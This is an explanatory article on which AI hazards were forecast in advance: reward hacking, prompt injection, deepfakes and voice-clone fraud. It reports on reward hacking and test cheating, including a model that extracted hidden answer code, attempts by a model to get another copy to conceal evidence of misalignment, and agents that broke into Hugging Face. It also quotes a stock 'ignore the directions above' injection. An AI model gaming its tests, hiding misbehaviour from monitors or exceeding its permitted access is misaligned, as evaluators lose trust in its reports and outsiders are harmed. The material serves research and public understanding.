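# Which AI hazards were anticipated in advance and which arrived by surprise

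## What it means to anticipate a hazard

Since the mid-2010s, researchers have published lists of ways artificial intelligence (AI) could harm people. Some of the harms that followed were on those lists. Others came to light only after companies released products to the public, and many only partly matched an earlier warning. Comparing past warnings with what happened provides some of the only evidence about which methods of anticipating hazards work.

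*Reward hacking* means that a system scores well on the measure its designers use to train or test it, without doing what they wanted the measure to capture. Amodei, Olah and colleagues described it in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in June 2016, years before chatbots built on large language models reached the public. Their example was an imaginary office-cleaning robot, rewarded for an office free of messes. The robot switches off its own vision so that it finds no messes, or covers them with something it cannot see through.

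*Prompt injection* is text from an untrusted source that a model follows as if it were an instruction from its operator or user. The name dates from *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, a blog post that Willison (2022) published on 12 September 2022. It discussed an example that Riley Goodside had posted the day before. Goodside had asked GPT-3, OpenAI's text-generating model, to translate a sentence that told it to ignore the directions above and print a taunt. GPT-3 printed the taunt instead of translating the sentence into French. Willison (2022) reported in a second post that by 16 September pranksters had derailed a GPT-3 bot on Twitter the same way. The AI Incident Database (2022), a public catalogue of AI failures, filed Willison's first post as a report on the hijacked bot.

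Whether prompt injection came as a surprise depends on what counts as foreseeing it. The attack takes only one typed sentence, but it had no name until a product was already vulnerable to it, even though researchers had already described a failure that may require a fairly sophisticated agent to become dangerous. The general problem was old, however. Hackaday's *What's Old Is New Again* (2022) compared prompt injection to SQL injection, a familiar attack in which a database treats a user's data as a command.

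### Hazards, harms and how the models work

A *hazard* is a property or use of an AI system that could cause harm, and the *harm* is the damage once it happens. A *failure mode* is a known way in which a model goes wrong, even if it has only been seen in tests. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) cites a test in which medical practitioners asked a chatbot based on GPT-3 whether a fictitious patient should kill themselves. It answered "I think you should". The answer exposed a failure mode but caused no harm, because the patient did not exist. Offering the same chatbot to real patients would have created a hazard.

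Most of the hazards involve *language models*. A language model assigns a probability p(w₁, …, wₙ) to any sequence of tokens, which are words or smaller units such as characters. Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues (2022) point out in *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* that the model itself produces a probability distribution, and that text comes from sampling it. In a typical chatbot, the program repeatedly uses the model to compute p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁), the probability of each possible next token given the text so far, then draws one and adds it to the text. The text so far includes the prompt, which the operator and the user supply. Developers get the probabilities by training the model on web pages, books and similar material until its predictions resemble that material.

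*Fine-tuning* means training an already trained model further on a smaller set of examples, for instance to make a general model answer customers politely. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Typically, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the first model is then trained to give answers that the second scores highly.

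*Red teaming* means trying to make a system misbehave to find its faults. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) borrowed the practice from cybersecurity and the military, where a "red team" attacks its own organisation's systems without doing lasting damage. They noted that systematic stress-testing of real-world AI systems had only just begun. Much of the later record of AI failures comes from red teaming, done with or without the permission of the company that built the system.

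### Five questions and a rule about dates

"Was it predicted?" bundles together several questions that can have different answers. Taken apart, they are these:

1. Did anyone describe this kind of hazard?
2. Did they identify its cause?
3. Did they name the setting in which it would appear, and the victims?
4. Did they get its scale and timing right?
5. Did anyone able to act respond?

The last question concerns the audience more than the forecaster. A warning can be right in every detail and change nothing.

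Only a *dated record* counts as evidence, meaning a document with a date that anyone can check and that precedes the first known real-world harm. People's recollections don't count because of hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable after learning of it. The relevant date is normally the publication date. Brundage and colleagues held the workshop behind their report a year before publishing it, but outsiders had nothing to act on until the report came out in February 2018.

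The rule requires only that a warning appear before the first victim, no matter how long before. A post published four days ahead counts, and so does a paper published six years ahead. This is one reason to ask separately about the response, since an operator can do very little in four days.

*Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* (Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford, 2020) gives reason to think that forecasts often go wrong about where harm will occur and who will suffer it. The study covers 35 preprints of papers accepted by NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference that had begun asking for statements on the possible harms of submitted work. Even though the conference had expressly asked them to look ahead, researchers often left out whole groups of people, counted only mass disasters or setbacks for a company as harm, or put the responsibility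 on later users. Those with theoretical papers tended to claim they were exempt. The sample is small, and some statements may have changed before final publication.

Boyarskaya and colleagues quote David Collingridge's 1982 principle, which explains part of the difficulty: early in a technology's life, when changing it is easy, nobody can foresee the need, and by the time the need is plain, change is slow and expensive. The five questions provide a way to test this. If Collingridge was right, forecasts of a hazard's kind and cause should come early, and forecasts of its victims and scale should come late or not at all.

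### One fraud, two forecasts

The following fraud and the two forecasts that preceded it are invented. In 2024, a gang clones young people's voices from videos they have posted online, phones their grandparents and begs for bail money. Within a year, 3,000 pensioners in one country lose €20 million. In 2017, a commentator had told a magazine that criminals would use AI. In 2018, a bank's security team had written that by the end of 2021 criminals would clone a company director's voice from recorded speeches, phone the accounts department and order a transfer.

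| Question | "Criminals will use AI" (2017) | A director's cloned voice, by the end of 2021 (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of hazard | Only in the loosest sense; almost any crime with software in it would fit | Yes: impersonation by telephone |
| Cause | No | Yes: voice cloning from public recordings |
| Setting and victims | No | Wrong: accounts staff at work, not pensioners at home |
| Scale and timing | No date to miss, no scale | More than two years too early; no figure for losses |
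| Response | None; there was nothing to act on | Partial: firms began calling back before paying, but banks did not warn private customers |

The security team got the victims and the date wrong, while the commentator made no mistakes because he or she said almost nothing. But only the security team's forecast led anyone to change a procedure. In 2024, a journalist could truthfully have written either that experts had predicted AI fraud or that nobody had predicted fraud aimed at grandparents. Neither headline would help a bank decide how seriously to take the next warning. The bank needs to know that the method, but not the target, was foreseeable six years ahead.

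### Three yardsticks

Real forecasts mostly fall somewhere between the commentator and the security team. Three of them range widely enough to measure many different hazards against.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by six researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, is the earliest. It covers *accidents*, which it defines as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from poor design, and looks for the points where building a learning system could go wrong. The designer may write down the wrong objective, which leads to reward hacking or to side effects, such as a robot knocking over a vase because doing so is quicker. The designer may know the right objective but find it impractical to check often, so the system extrapolates badly from a few checks. Even with the right objective, the learning may go wrong because the robot experiments with a wet mop in an electrical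 outlet, or because it moves from an office to a factory floor where its habits are dangerous.

Amodei and colleagues did not say when these problems would arise, but they named three trends that would make them worse: wider use of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), more complex agents and environments, and more autonomy. They also wrote that software that only advises people, such as speech systems, can usually do only limited damage. That hedged remark was reasonable in 2016, but it steered attention away from programs that only talk. The paper is the strongest of the three on what causes the hazards, but its example of where they occur and what they harm is a robot knocking over a vase.

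A later paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), matches three of the five problems to one real-world case each and examines what the existing frameworks leave out. Because the cases were chosen to fit, they can show that a problem occurs, but measuring what share of actual failures the original list covered would require comparing it with incident records.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* covers people who use AI to do damage on purpose, a subject *Concrete Problems* left out. It has 26 authors and grew out of a workshop in Oxford on 19 and 20 February 2017, where specialists in AI, cybersecurity, drones and counterterrorism worked through scenarios and then defences. Brundage and Avin, who chaired the workshop, drafted the report with colleagues and sent it to the participants and other experts. Two of the 26, Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, had also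 co-written *Concrete Problems*, so the two papers are not fully independent evidence where they agree.

Brundage and colleagues reasoned from general properties of AI systems to changes in attacks. If software can do the skilled part of a crime cheaply and in many copies, more people can commit that crime, more often and against more targets. If it can do what no human can, new crimes appear. They applied this reasoning to digital, physical and political security and added illustrative scenarios, some written as short fiction. In one scenario, a bomb hidden in a cleaning robot kills a finance minister. They stated that the scenarios were not "intended to be definitive forecasts", so a scenario that never happened should not count fully as a failed prediction, nor one that did happen as a fully successful one.

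The report's scope statement limits it to technologies already available or "plausible in the next 5 years", but a co-author, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, spoke of "the next five to ten years" in the University of Cambridge's *Global AI experts sound the alarm*. The difference matters for scoring the report's predictions, because five years ended in February 2023 and ten will not end until February 2028. The five-year limit also applies only to the technology, which criminals may take a while to adopt.

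The most recent yardstick comes from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Weidinger and 22 colleagues published it as a long report in December 2021 and as a conference paper in June 2022. They held horizon-scanning workshops, in which researchers from several disciplines tried to list what could go wrong, then searched the literature for gaps and arrived at 21 risks in six areas: discrimination and hate speech, leaks of private or dangerous information, misinformation, malicious use, harms from conversing with a human-like system, and environmental and economic damage. They left out risks that depended on capabilities several years away, and called the 2021 report a "snapshot in time" that would probably miss risks that only become visible later.

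The DeepMind work labels each risk as observed or anticipated. The 2022 paper describes observed risks as those that "have already been evidenced" in language models, and anticipated risks as those that have not yet appeared but seem likely enough to deserve attention. Its headings divide about evenly between the two, with fraud and scams labeled as anticipated. This work separates forecasts from reports more openly than any other yardstick, so it is the easiest to score.

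"Observed" means that someone has seen a model behave in the way described, not necessarily that anyone has been harmed. The 2021 report labels material harm from bad medical or legal information as observed, and its example is the chatbot with the fictitious patient. An entry can therefore record what a model has done while only forecasting the harm to people. Disinformation was labelled "anticipated" in 2021 and "observed" in 2022, although both versions rest on much the same evidence, including a college student's fake blog post written with GPT-3. The new label mostly reflects a change in how Weidinger and colleagues judged that evidence.

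Omitting a hazard counts against one of these documents only if the hazard fell within its scope. *Concrete Problems* set misuse aside, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* set accidents aside, and the 2022 DeepMind paper excluded risks tied to particular applications, such as chatbots for psychotherapy. That last exclusion was sensible because the paper was about the underlying models, but it left the risks to people who turn to a chatbot in distress largely outside the most systematic forecast of the three.

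## Reward hacking, predicted from theory

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) considered a learning machine that decides when to push the button in a future war. It would have to learn from war games, because enough real wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival. A milder example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, which bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns he should have stopped production six months earlier.

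Wiener had seen checkers programs beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. He concluded that anyone using a machine too fast to interrupt had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He blamed much of the danger on speed, although a slow machine with the wrong purpose can do the same damage if nobody checks it.

Economists have their own version of this problem, *Goodhart's law*, named after Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the modern formulation as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" and traces it to a 1996 book chapter by Keith Hoskin. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues applied the law to their cleaning robot example. A designer notices that the robot cleans more when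 it uses more bleach and rewards it for using bleach, so the robot pours the bleach down the drain.

Two years earlier, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom had applied the same worry to machines far more capable than people. Given the goal of making people smile, such a machine might paralyse their faces into permanent grins. Amodei and colleagues thought such extreme scenarios were unnecessary and invited speculation, so they looked for causes that would apply to ordinary machine learning. A cleaning robot that sees only part of an office, and is rewarded for seeing no mess, can earn its reward by not looking. A more complicated agent has more bugs to exploit, including those in the software that computes its reward. An agent that plays a board game could tamper with the sensor that counts the score.

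"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) based its warning about reward hacking on experiments as well as theory. It cited an electronic circuit that a genetic algorithm had designed to keep time, but which had turned into a radio that picked up emissions from a nearby PC. Game-playing agents were also already winning by exploiting glitches. Researchers had therefore seen reward hacking in the laboratory by 2016, and the paper predicted that it would persist in more capable systems, where it could do more damage.

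### How a proxy comes apart from its goal

A designer usually has a goal, such as a clean house, that no instrument measures directly, so they choose a *proxy reward*, a number that a computer can calculate and that normally tracks progress towards the goal. Training adjusts the system towards whatever behaviour raises this number. At first, the easiest way to raise it is often to do the job. Once doing the job yields no further gains, more training increasingly favours other ways of raising the number, and the gap between the proxy and the goal widens.

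*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) makes this precise with a robot and three rooms. Suppose that cleaning the attic is worth 1 to the household and cleaning both the bedroom and kitchen is worth 2, but the proxy gives a reward of 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms. A robot that chooses between the two jobs by proxy reward will clean the attic, although the household would prefer the other job. In general, let J_true(S) and J_proxy(S) be the total true and proxy rewards for cleaning a set of rooms S. The proxy is *hackable* if it ranks some two sets, S₁ and S₂, in the opposite order from the true reward, so that J_true(S₁) > J_true(S₂) but J_proxy(S₁) < J_proxy(S₂).

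*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, another version of the same paper, proves a theorem about agents that can choose their actions with any probabilities. For these agents, every proxy is hackable unless it ranks all behaviour exactly as the true reward does, or one of the two rewards is constant and so ranks nothing. Roughly, this is because such an agent can adjust its behaviour slightly in any direction, and unless both rewards increase in the same direction, some slight adjustment raises one and lowers the other. Useful unhackable proxies do exist when the set of possible behaviours is finite. The theorem doesn't establish whether training will find the harmful adjustment, and experiments are needed to test that.

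### The boat race and the human-feedback remedy

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* appeared in December 2016, six months after *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gave the example of the cleaning robot. It describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly hit three targets as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored on average 20 percent more than human players. Dario Amodei, who had helped make the forecast in the earlier paper, wrote the post with Jack Clark.

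They suggested several remedies, including having the agent imitate human players or letting people rate its behaviour. They thought a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the boat from going in circles. But human feedback turned out to have loopholes too. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2017 experiment in which an agent that was supposed to learn to grasp an object instead learned to hover between the object and the camera, which fooled the human evaluator.

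Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind had collected about 60 such cases of *specification gaming*, behaviour that satisfies an objective as written without achieving its purpose. An agent that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the red block over. A simulated robot that was supposed to walk instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. The collection included many kinds of loophole but gave no measure of how often agents used them, because nobody had counted the agents that behaved as intended.

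Krakovna and colleagues also explained why researchers could find some satisfaction in these cases. An agent that finds a loophole is evidence to an algorithm designer that the learning algorithm works, and it is a problem only for someone who wants the intended task done, such as stacking blocks.

### Measuring the rise and fall

Language models brought reward hacking closer to commercial products. The weak point in RLHF is the *reward model*, a second model that represents people's preferences. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) cites work from 2020 in which language models produced text that the reward model rated very highly and human raters rated badly.

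Gao and colleagues set out to measure how far a developer can optimise a language model against a reward model before this happens. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they replaced the human raters with a large "gold" reward model. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy models on most of the comparisons. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and scored its answers with the gold model.

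The simpler of their two methods was *best-of-n sampling*: the language model writes n answers, and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. A larger n means stronger optimisation. To express that strength as a distance from the starting model, Gao and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models give every text the same probability and grows as their probabilities diverge. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, using the natural logarithm, and its square root is the distance d. The gold score, standing in for true quality, followed this curve:

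R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here α sets how steeply quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The following table uses illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.3.

| Answers sampled (n) | Distance (d) | True quality (R) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.66 |
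| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.16 |

With these numbers, quality peaks at 0.83 when the model writes roughly 43 answers. A developer who samples 60,000 loses four-fifths of that gain, even though the proxy score keeps rising. For reinforcement learning, the fitted curve was R(d) = d(α − β log d), which also rises to a peak, at d = e^(α/β − 1), and then falls.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, and the formula predicted the new results well. This was a quantitative forecast, although it concerned a laboratory set-up.

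One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten answers, the proxy gave its highest score to "A sponge", which the gold model also scored highly. Among 100 answers, the proxy's top-scoring answer was about a tornado full of sharp debris. Its proxy score was nearly four times that of the sponge, but its gold score was below zero. Among 30,000 answers, the top-scoring one was about a pothole, and the gold model scored it slightly above the sponge. Results for single questions are noisy, and the smooth curve appears only in averages over many questions.

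Random error in the proxy does not explain the fall. Suppose that the proxy equals true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Then half of every apparent gain is real, and harder selection still helps. Gao and colleagues instead attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the proxy learned from. If longer answers were better in its training examples, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra words have stopped helping. (Over-optimising for human approval can likewise produce flattery, the subject of the section on sycophancy.)

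Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train directly on preferences, with GPT-4's judgements as a stand-in for true quality. Both this experiment and Gao and colleagues' used a model as the judge, so neither shows where quality would peak if humans judged it. Gao and colleagues also warned that their curves might not hold for systems that can actively manipulate the proxy, which their own models were too weak to do.

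### Cheating on the tests

Models that work around their tests are now a practical problem for evaluators. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) measures the capabilities and risks of AI systems. Its *Progress Report* (2025), which covers June to August of that year, describes how it monitored models' *chain of thought*, the reasoning they write out before answering, to catalogue reward hacking in its own evaluations. METR concluded that the models were aware that users did not want them to cheat and cheated anyway. An automated review of the reasoning of GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, found many cases of reward hacking.

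"Aware" is METR's interpretation, but the cases differ from the boat race because a language model can write down what the user wants and then do something else, whereas the boat agent had only the score to guide it.

Software offers many opportunities for reward hacking because developers often judge code by automated tests, which are only a proxy for whether it works. When METR ran an agent on a small set of real programming tasks, the agent's code often passed every test but very rarely passed manual review. That result alone does not prove cheating, since an agent could write poor code without trying to game the tests. *ImpossibleBench*, a 2025 benchmark described in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), removes this ambiguity by giving coding agents tests that contradict the written specification, so an agent can pass them all only by breaking a rule.

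By 2026, cheating had undermined one of the best-known measures of AI progress. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines a model's *50% time horizon* as how long people typically take on tasks that the model completes half the time. In the paper's first measurements, leading models had time horizons of about 50 minutes. On 26 June 2026, OpenAI introduced a new flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). METR (2026) tested Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

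Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the number of tasks at over 100, from a few minutes to a day of human work. What the results meant depended on how METR scored the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
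| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is at least 23 times the lowest. Counting cheating as failure may understate the ability of a model that could have solved the task honestly, and counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. For an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR could give a single estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes.

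METR noted that prompts and the exact wording of tasks can affect how often Sol cheats, so the rate is not a fixed property of the model. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post before publication. METR wrote that the review had not changed its conclusions, and that the public should not rely on the arrangement as formal oversight.

### How much the warnings got right

The forecasters predicted the kind of hazard and its cause very well. The 2016 passage described agents exploiting bugs in the software that computes their reward and tampering with the means of scoring. METR's examples from GPT-5.6 Sol, ten years later, fit that description closely. The passage was much more specific than Goodhart's law, which would earn the forecasters little credit on its own because it applies equally to schoolchildren cramming for an exam.

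Earlier work came close to predicting coding agents that rig their tests. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) lists the code that implements a reward model among the things an agent might interfere with. Krakovna and colleagues imagined a traffic system exploiting security holes in its own infrastructure, and *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* describes AI scientists falsifying data because their reward depended on novel findings. The victims differ more from those in the early examples, which featured messy offices and bankrupt factory owners. Today they include programmers who accept faulty code and evaluators who can no longer tell how capable a model is.

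OpenAI had put CoastRunners in an internal benchmark for racing games, assuming that the score reflected success at racing. The boat's behavior made the score a poor measure of that success, an early hint of the problem evaluators would face. The stakes were trivial then, but in 2026 METR had to judge whether Sol could fully automate AI research. It concluded that Sol could not, relying on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI progress.

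Forecasts of scale and timing were correct in direction but had no dates. Amodei and colleagues expected reward hacking to grow with the use of reinforcement learning, which OpenAI now uses to train its reasoning models. But greater capability does not necessarily make reward hacking worse. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a larger language model over-optimised no more than a smaller one. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* notes that the field still lacks a theory of when and why reward hacking happens. No one predicted when it would harm outsiders, as it did in July 2026 when OpenAI agents undergoing a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face.

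Several of the people who issued the warnings worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and they developed human feedback partly to replace faulty hand-written rewards. But each remedy introduced a new proxy. Collecting fresh feedback during training helps, with diminishing returns. If training covers a distance d in k equal rounds, each with new feedback, Gao and colleagues calculate a gain of βd log k over a single round, so going from one round to two gains as much as going from two to four. They derived this under simplifying assumptions and did not test it. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) adds that their work gave no explicit law for the effect of having more preference data, so developers cannot use it to work out how much would be enough.

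Developers can also stop optimizing early, and in Gao and colleagues' experiments the standard penalty for moving too far from the starting model had much the same effect. But to stop at the right point, developers need to know where true quality peaks, and they use a proxy because true quality is hard to measure. For years there was also little pressure to find a general solution. The boat's behavior was merely amusing, and Amodei and colleagues pointed out that developers could fix a broken advertising algorithm after a temporary loss of revenue.

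Catching the cheating is easier than curing it. Amodei and colleagues had proposed "trip wires", deliberate loopholes that raise an alarm when an agent uses them, and ImpossibleBench works on a similar principle. Once developers train a model to avoid alarms, however, the alarm itself becomes a proxy, and a model that hides its cheating scores as well as one that has stopped. (Training on reward hacks can also lead to much broader misbehaviour, a result covered under emergent misalignment.)

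For this reason METR approved of OpenAI's decision not to train against the chain of thought, and found it reassuring that Sol's cheating was so easy to see. If future models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had learned to evade detection. OpenAI had already reported incidents in which the model tried to instruct another copy to conceal evidence of misalignment. A fall in detected cheating could therefore mean either that models were cheating less or that the monitoring had stopped working. METR wrote that telling which would require deep access to a developer's internal systems.

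## Deepfakes, forecast as a political threat

A *deepfake* is an AI-made or AI-altered image, video or voice that passes for a real person. The name comes from a Reddit user, "deepfakes", who in late 2017 posted videos with actresses' faces put on the bodies of pornography performers. Two 2018 forecasts of where this technology would lead were mostly about politics and public life.

"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence", a report Brundage and colleagues published in February 2018, included a scenario in which people make realistic videos of state leaders saying inflammatory things they never said. As evidence, they cited computer-generated faces, which had gone from crude to nearly photographic between 2014 and 2017, and companies that were starting to sell software that imitated a particular person's voice. They thought recording technology still had an edge over forgery, but that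 better forgeries could undermine trust in video and make it easier for guilty people to deny what a camera had recorded.

The law professors Chesney and Citron (2018) described a wider range of harms in *Deep Fakes*, which they posted in July 2018 and revised until December 2019. They identified two kinds of harm to individuals and organisations, exploitation and sabotage, and nine kinds of harm to society, from rigged elections to diplomatic crises.

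Chesney and Citron's argument about elections was mostly about timing. They thought a forger could do the most damage at a "decisional chokepoint", a short period in which people make a choice they can't take back. A fake has to come out early enough before polling day to spread, but too late for the candidate to disprove it. They cited the French presidential election of 2017 as a near miss, because Russian hackers stole and altered documents from Emmanuel Macron's campaign but released them early enough for his team and journalists to expose the flaws. They wrote that well-timed deepfakes were "bound to tip an outcome sooner or later", but gave no date, so no single election can prove them wrong.

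### Pornography came first

Timothy Anderson, a Stanford engineer, dates the opening of Reddit's deepfakes forum to 2 November 2017, more than three months before Brundage and colleagues published their report. By 25 January 2018 it had 15,000 members, according to The Next Web (2018), and another Reddit user had released FakeApp, which people could run without understanding the algorithm. Five days later, Engadget's *Fake porn is the new fake news, and the internet isn't ready* (2018) passed on a report that users were making videos of everyday people as well as celebrities. The forum had more than 100,000 users before Reddit closed it.

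Face-swapping programs of this kind typically trained one neural network to reduce photographs of two people to a compact description of pose and expression. A separate network for each person learned to redraw that person's face from the description. To swap the faces, the program gave the description of one person's face to the network that drew the other's. Training required many photographs. A New York Times reporter got a semi-realistic result from FakeApp with 1,861 pictures of himself and 1,023 of the actor Chris Pratt. But anyone who posted a lot of pictures was already a possible target. Chesney and Citron also cite a man who made what he considered a good video of a girl from his high school with about 380 photographs from her Instagram and Facebook accounts.

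Neither forecast, therefore, described sexual deepfakes before there was a victim. Brundage and colleagues gave them one paragraph, as a development that occurred while they were writing. They noted that the Reddit forums clearly labelled the videos as fictitious, but still treated the videos mainly as an early sign that people would stop believing what they saw.

That reading is mistaken because a forged sex video can humiliate a woman even when every viewer knows it is fake, whereas a forged speech damages a politician only if somebody believes it. Some Reddit users made the same mistake, including one quoted in DW's *Reddit bans "deepfake" porn* who asked what the problem was if the videos were clearly fake.

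### The elections of 2024

In January 2024, the World Economic Forum called misinformation the most severe short-term global risk and warned that AI was amplifying it. The Knight First Amendment Institute later published *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, in which Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan compared such fears with what had happened. They took all 78 cases from WIRED magazine's list of known uses of AI in elections worldwide in 2024. For each case, they judged whether the maker intended to deceive and, if so, what the same deception would have cost without AI.

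Kapoor and Narayanan found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. A Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to talk to voters, and Venezuelan journalists used AI-generated presenters to avoid government reprisals. Another four cases were financial scams that used politicians' faces. The remaining 35 were political deceptions, from a year of elections around the world, and at least one of those was a video with a hired actor. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that, for each deceptive case, a forger could have made similar content without AI for a few hundred dollars at most.

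The case closest to the 2018 forecasts was a robocall before the New Hampshire primary, in which a clone of President Joe Biden's voice told people not to vote. The Federal Communications Commission fined the perpetrator $6 million. Because the message was recorded, a voice impersonator could also have made it. Nobody knows whether it stopped anyone from voting.

Forgers also made *cheap fakes*, which are deceptive media produced without AI. Someone slowed down Kamala Harris's speech in a video so that she seemed to slur her words. In India, an editor cut the word "not" from a speech by the opposition politician Rahul Gandhi, so that he appeared to predict his opponent's victory. Cheap fakes were seven times as common as AI-generated content in one catalogue of misinformation about the US election, and over 20 times as common as deepfakes in Bangladesh.

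Kapoor and Narayanan explain this by the demand for misinformation. People readily accept and share falsehoods that fit what they already believe, so a crude forgery is enough to convince them, and even an excellent one rarely persuades people who believe otherwise. On this account, more and better forgeries change little, because neither supply nor quality was limiting misinformation.

Both researchers had predicted in earlier essays that AI would not cause a misinformation disaster, so they were judging their own forecast. More seriously, they counted fakes and estimated costs but did not measure the effect on votes. A fake that swayed one voter in a hundred in a close race would look the same in their data as one that swayed nobody. They acknowledged that WIRED's list might have many gaps, although a separate list by the German Marshall Fund, covering a slightly longer period, had only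 133 entries. Fakes that circulated in private messages are probably the most likely to be missing. The count is good evidence against a flood of AI forgeries in 2024 but weaker evidence that none of them mattered. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections* also concludes that people had overestimated AI's influence on election results.

Precautions may have helped. Twenty US states had laws on AI-generated election misinformation, 15 of them passed in 2024, according to the R Street Institute's *Voters Should Prepare for AI Deepfakes Targeting Election Process*. Most required a label, while California, Minnesota and Texas banned such material outright. Google and OpenAI stopped their chatbots from answering election questions late in the US campaign. But these measures did little to stop anyone from slowing down a video or cutting a word out of it, and cheap fakes did circulate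 widely. If forged footage could easily swing an election, forgers had the means to do so without AI. Precautions therefore seem a weaker explanation for the quiet record of 2024 than the limited power of forgeries to change minds. (The general problem that precautions can make a good forecast look false comes up under warnings not borne out.)

The number of political deepfakes was low at first but has since grown. By April 2026, The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026) was reporting a surge in the United States, and Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology was urging platforms to renew the election commitments they had made in 2024. Most state laws still only required campaigns to disclose their use of AI. The increase supports the 2018 forecast that people would make fakes of politicians, but not the forecast that one of those fakes would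 tip an election.

### The liar's dividend

A politician can also benefit from deepfakes even if nobody makes one. Once the public knows that software can fake a video, someone caught on a genuine recording can more plausibly dismiss it as fake. Chesney and Citron called this benefit the *liar's dividend*. It grows as people learn about deepfakes, so warnings about the technology help to create it. Brundage and colleagues had pointed out five months earlier that deepfakes could make denial easier, but Chesney and Citron worked out how the effect operates.

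Politicians have since tried it. In August 2024, Donald Trump claimed that a genuine photograph of a crowd greeting Harris at Detroit's airport was made with AI. *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), by Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno, reports five survey experiments on more than 15,000 American adults that tested whether such claims work. Participants learned of real political scandals and then read hypothetical responses from the politicians involved. Dismissing the story as misinformation increased support for the politician when the evidence was a written report, but had little effect when it was a video.

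The tactic therefore exists, but in these experiments it worked worst against video, the evidence that deepfakes were supposed to discredit. The experiments predate the most realistic video generators, so this may change. *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* lists the liar's dividend among the real dangers of AI but doesn't count instances of it, so the low number of election fakes doesn't show that the dividend is small. *Don't Panic Yet*, another Knight Institute paper on AI and elections, argues that alarm about AI could itself reduce people's trust in democracy, which is close to Chesney and Citron's point about the downside of educating the public.

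### Fraud by voice and video

In a 2018 scenario on the automation of fraud, Brundage and colleagues suggested that chatbots might "eventually masquerade visually as another person in a video chat". In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, joined a video call with deepfakes of the chief financial officer and other colleagues, and made 15 transfers totalling about US$25 million. The scenario had correctly described the kind of hazard, its cause and the use of a video call. The fraud took place about six years after the report, a year beyond the horizon that the report set for the technology.

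Chesney and Citron had expected blackmailers to threaten people with fake videos, and swindlers to support false kidnapping claims with faked recordings of the supposed victim. They too predicted the method correctly but did not estimate how much money criminals would make from it.

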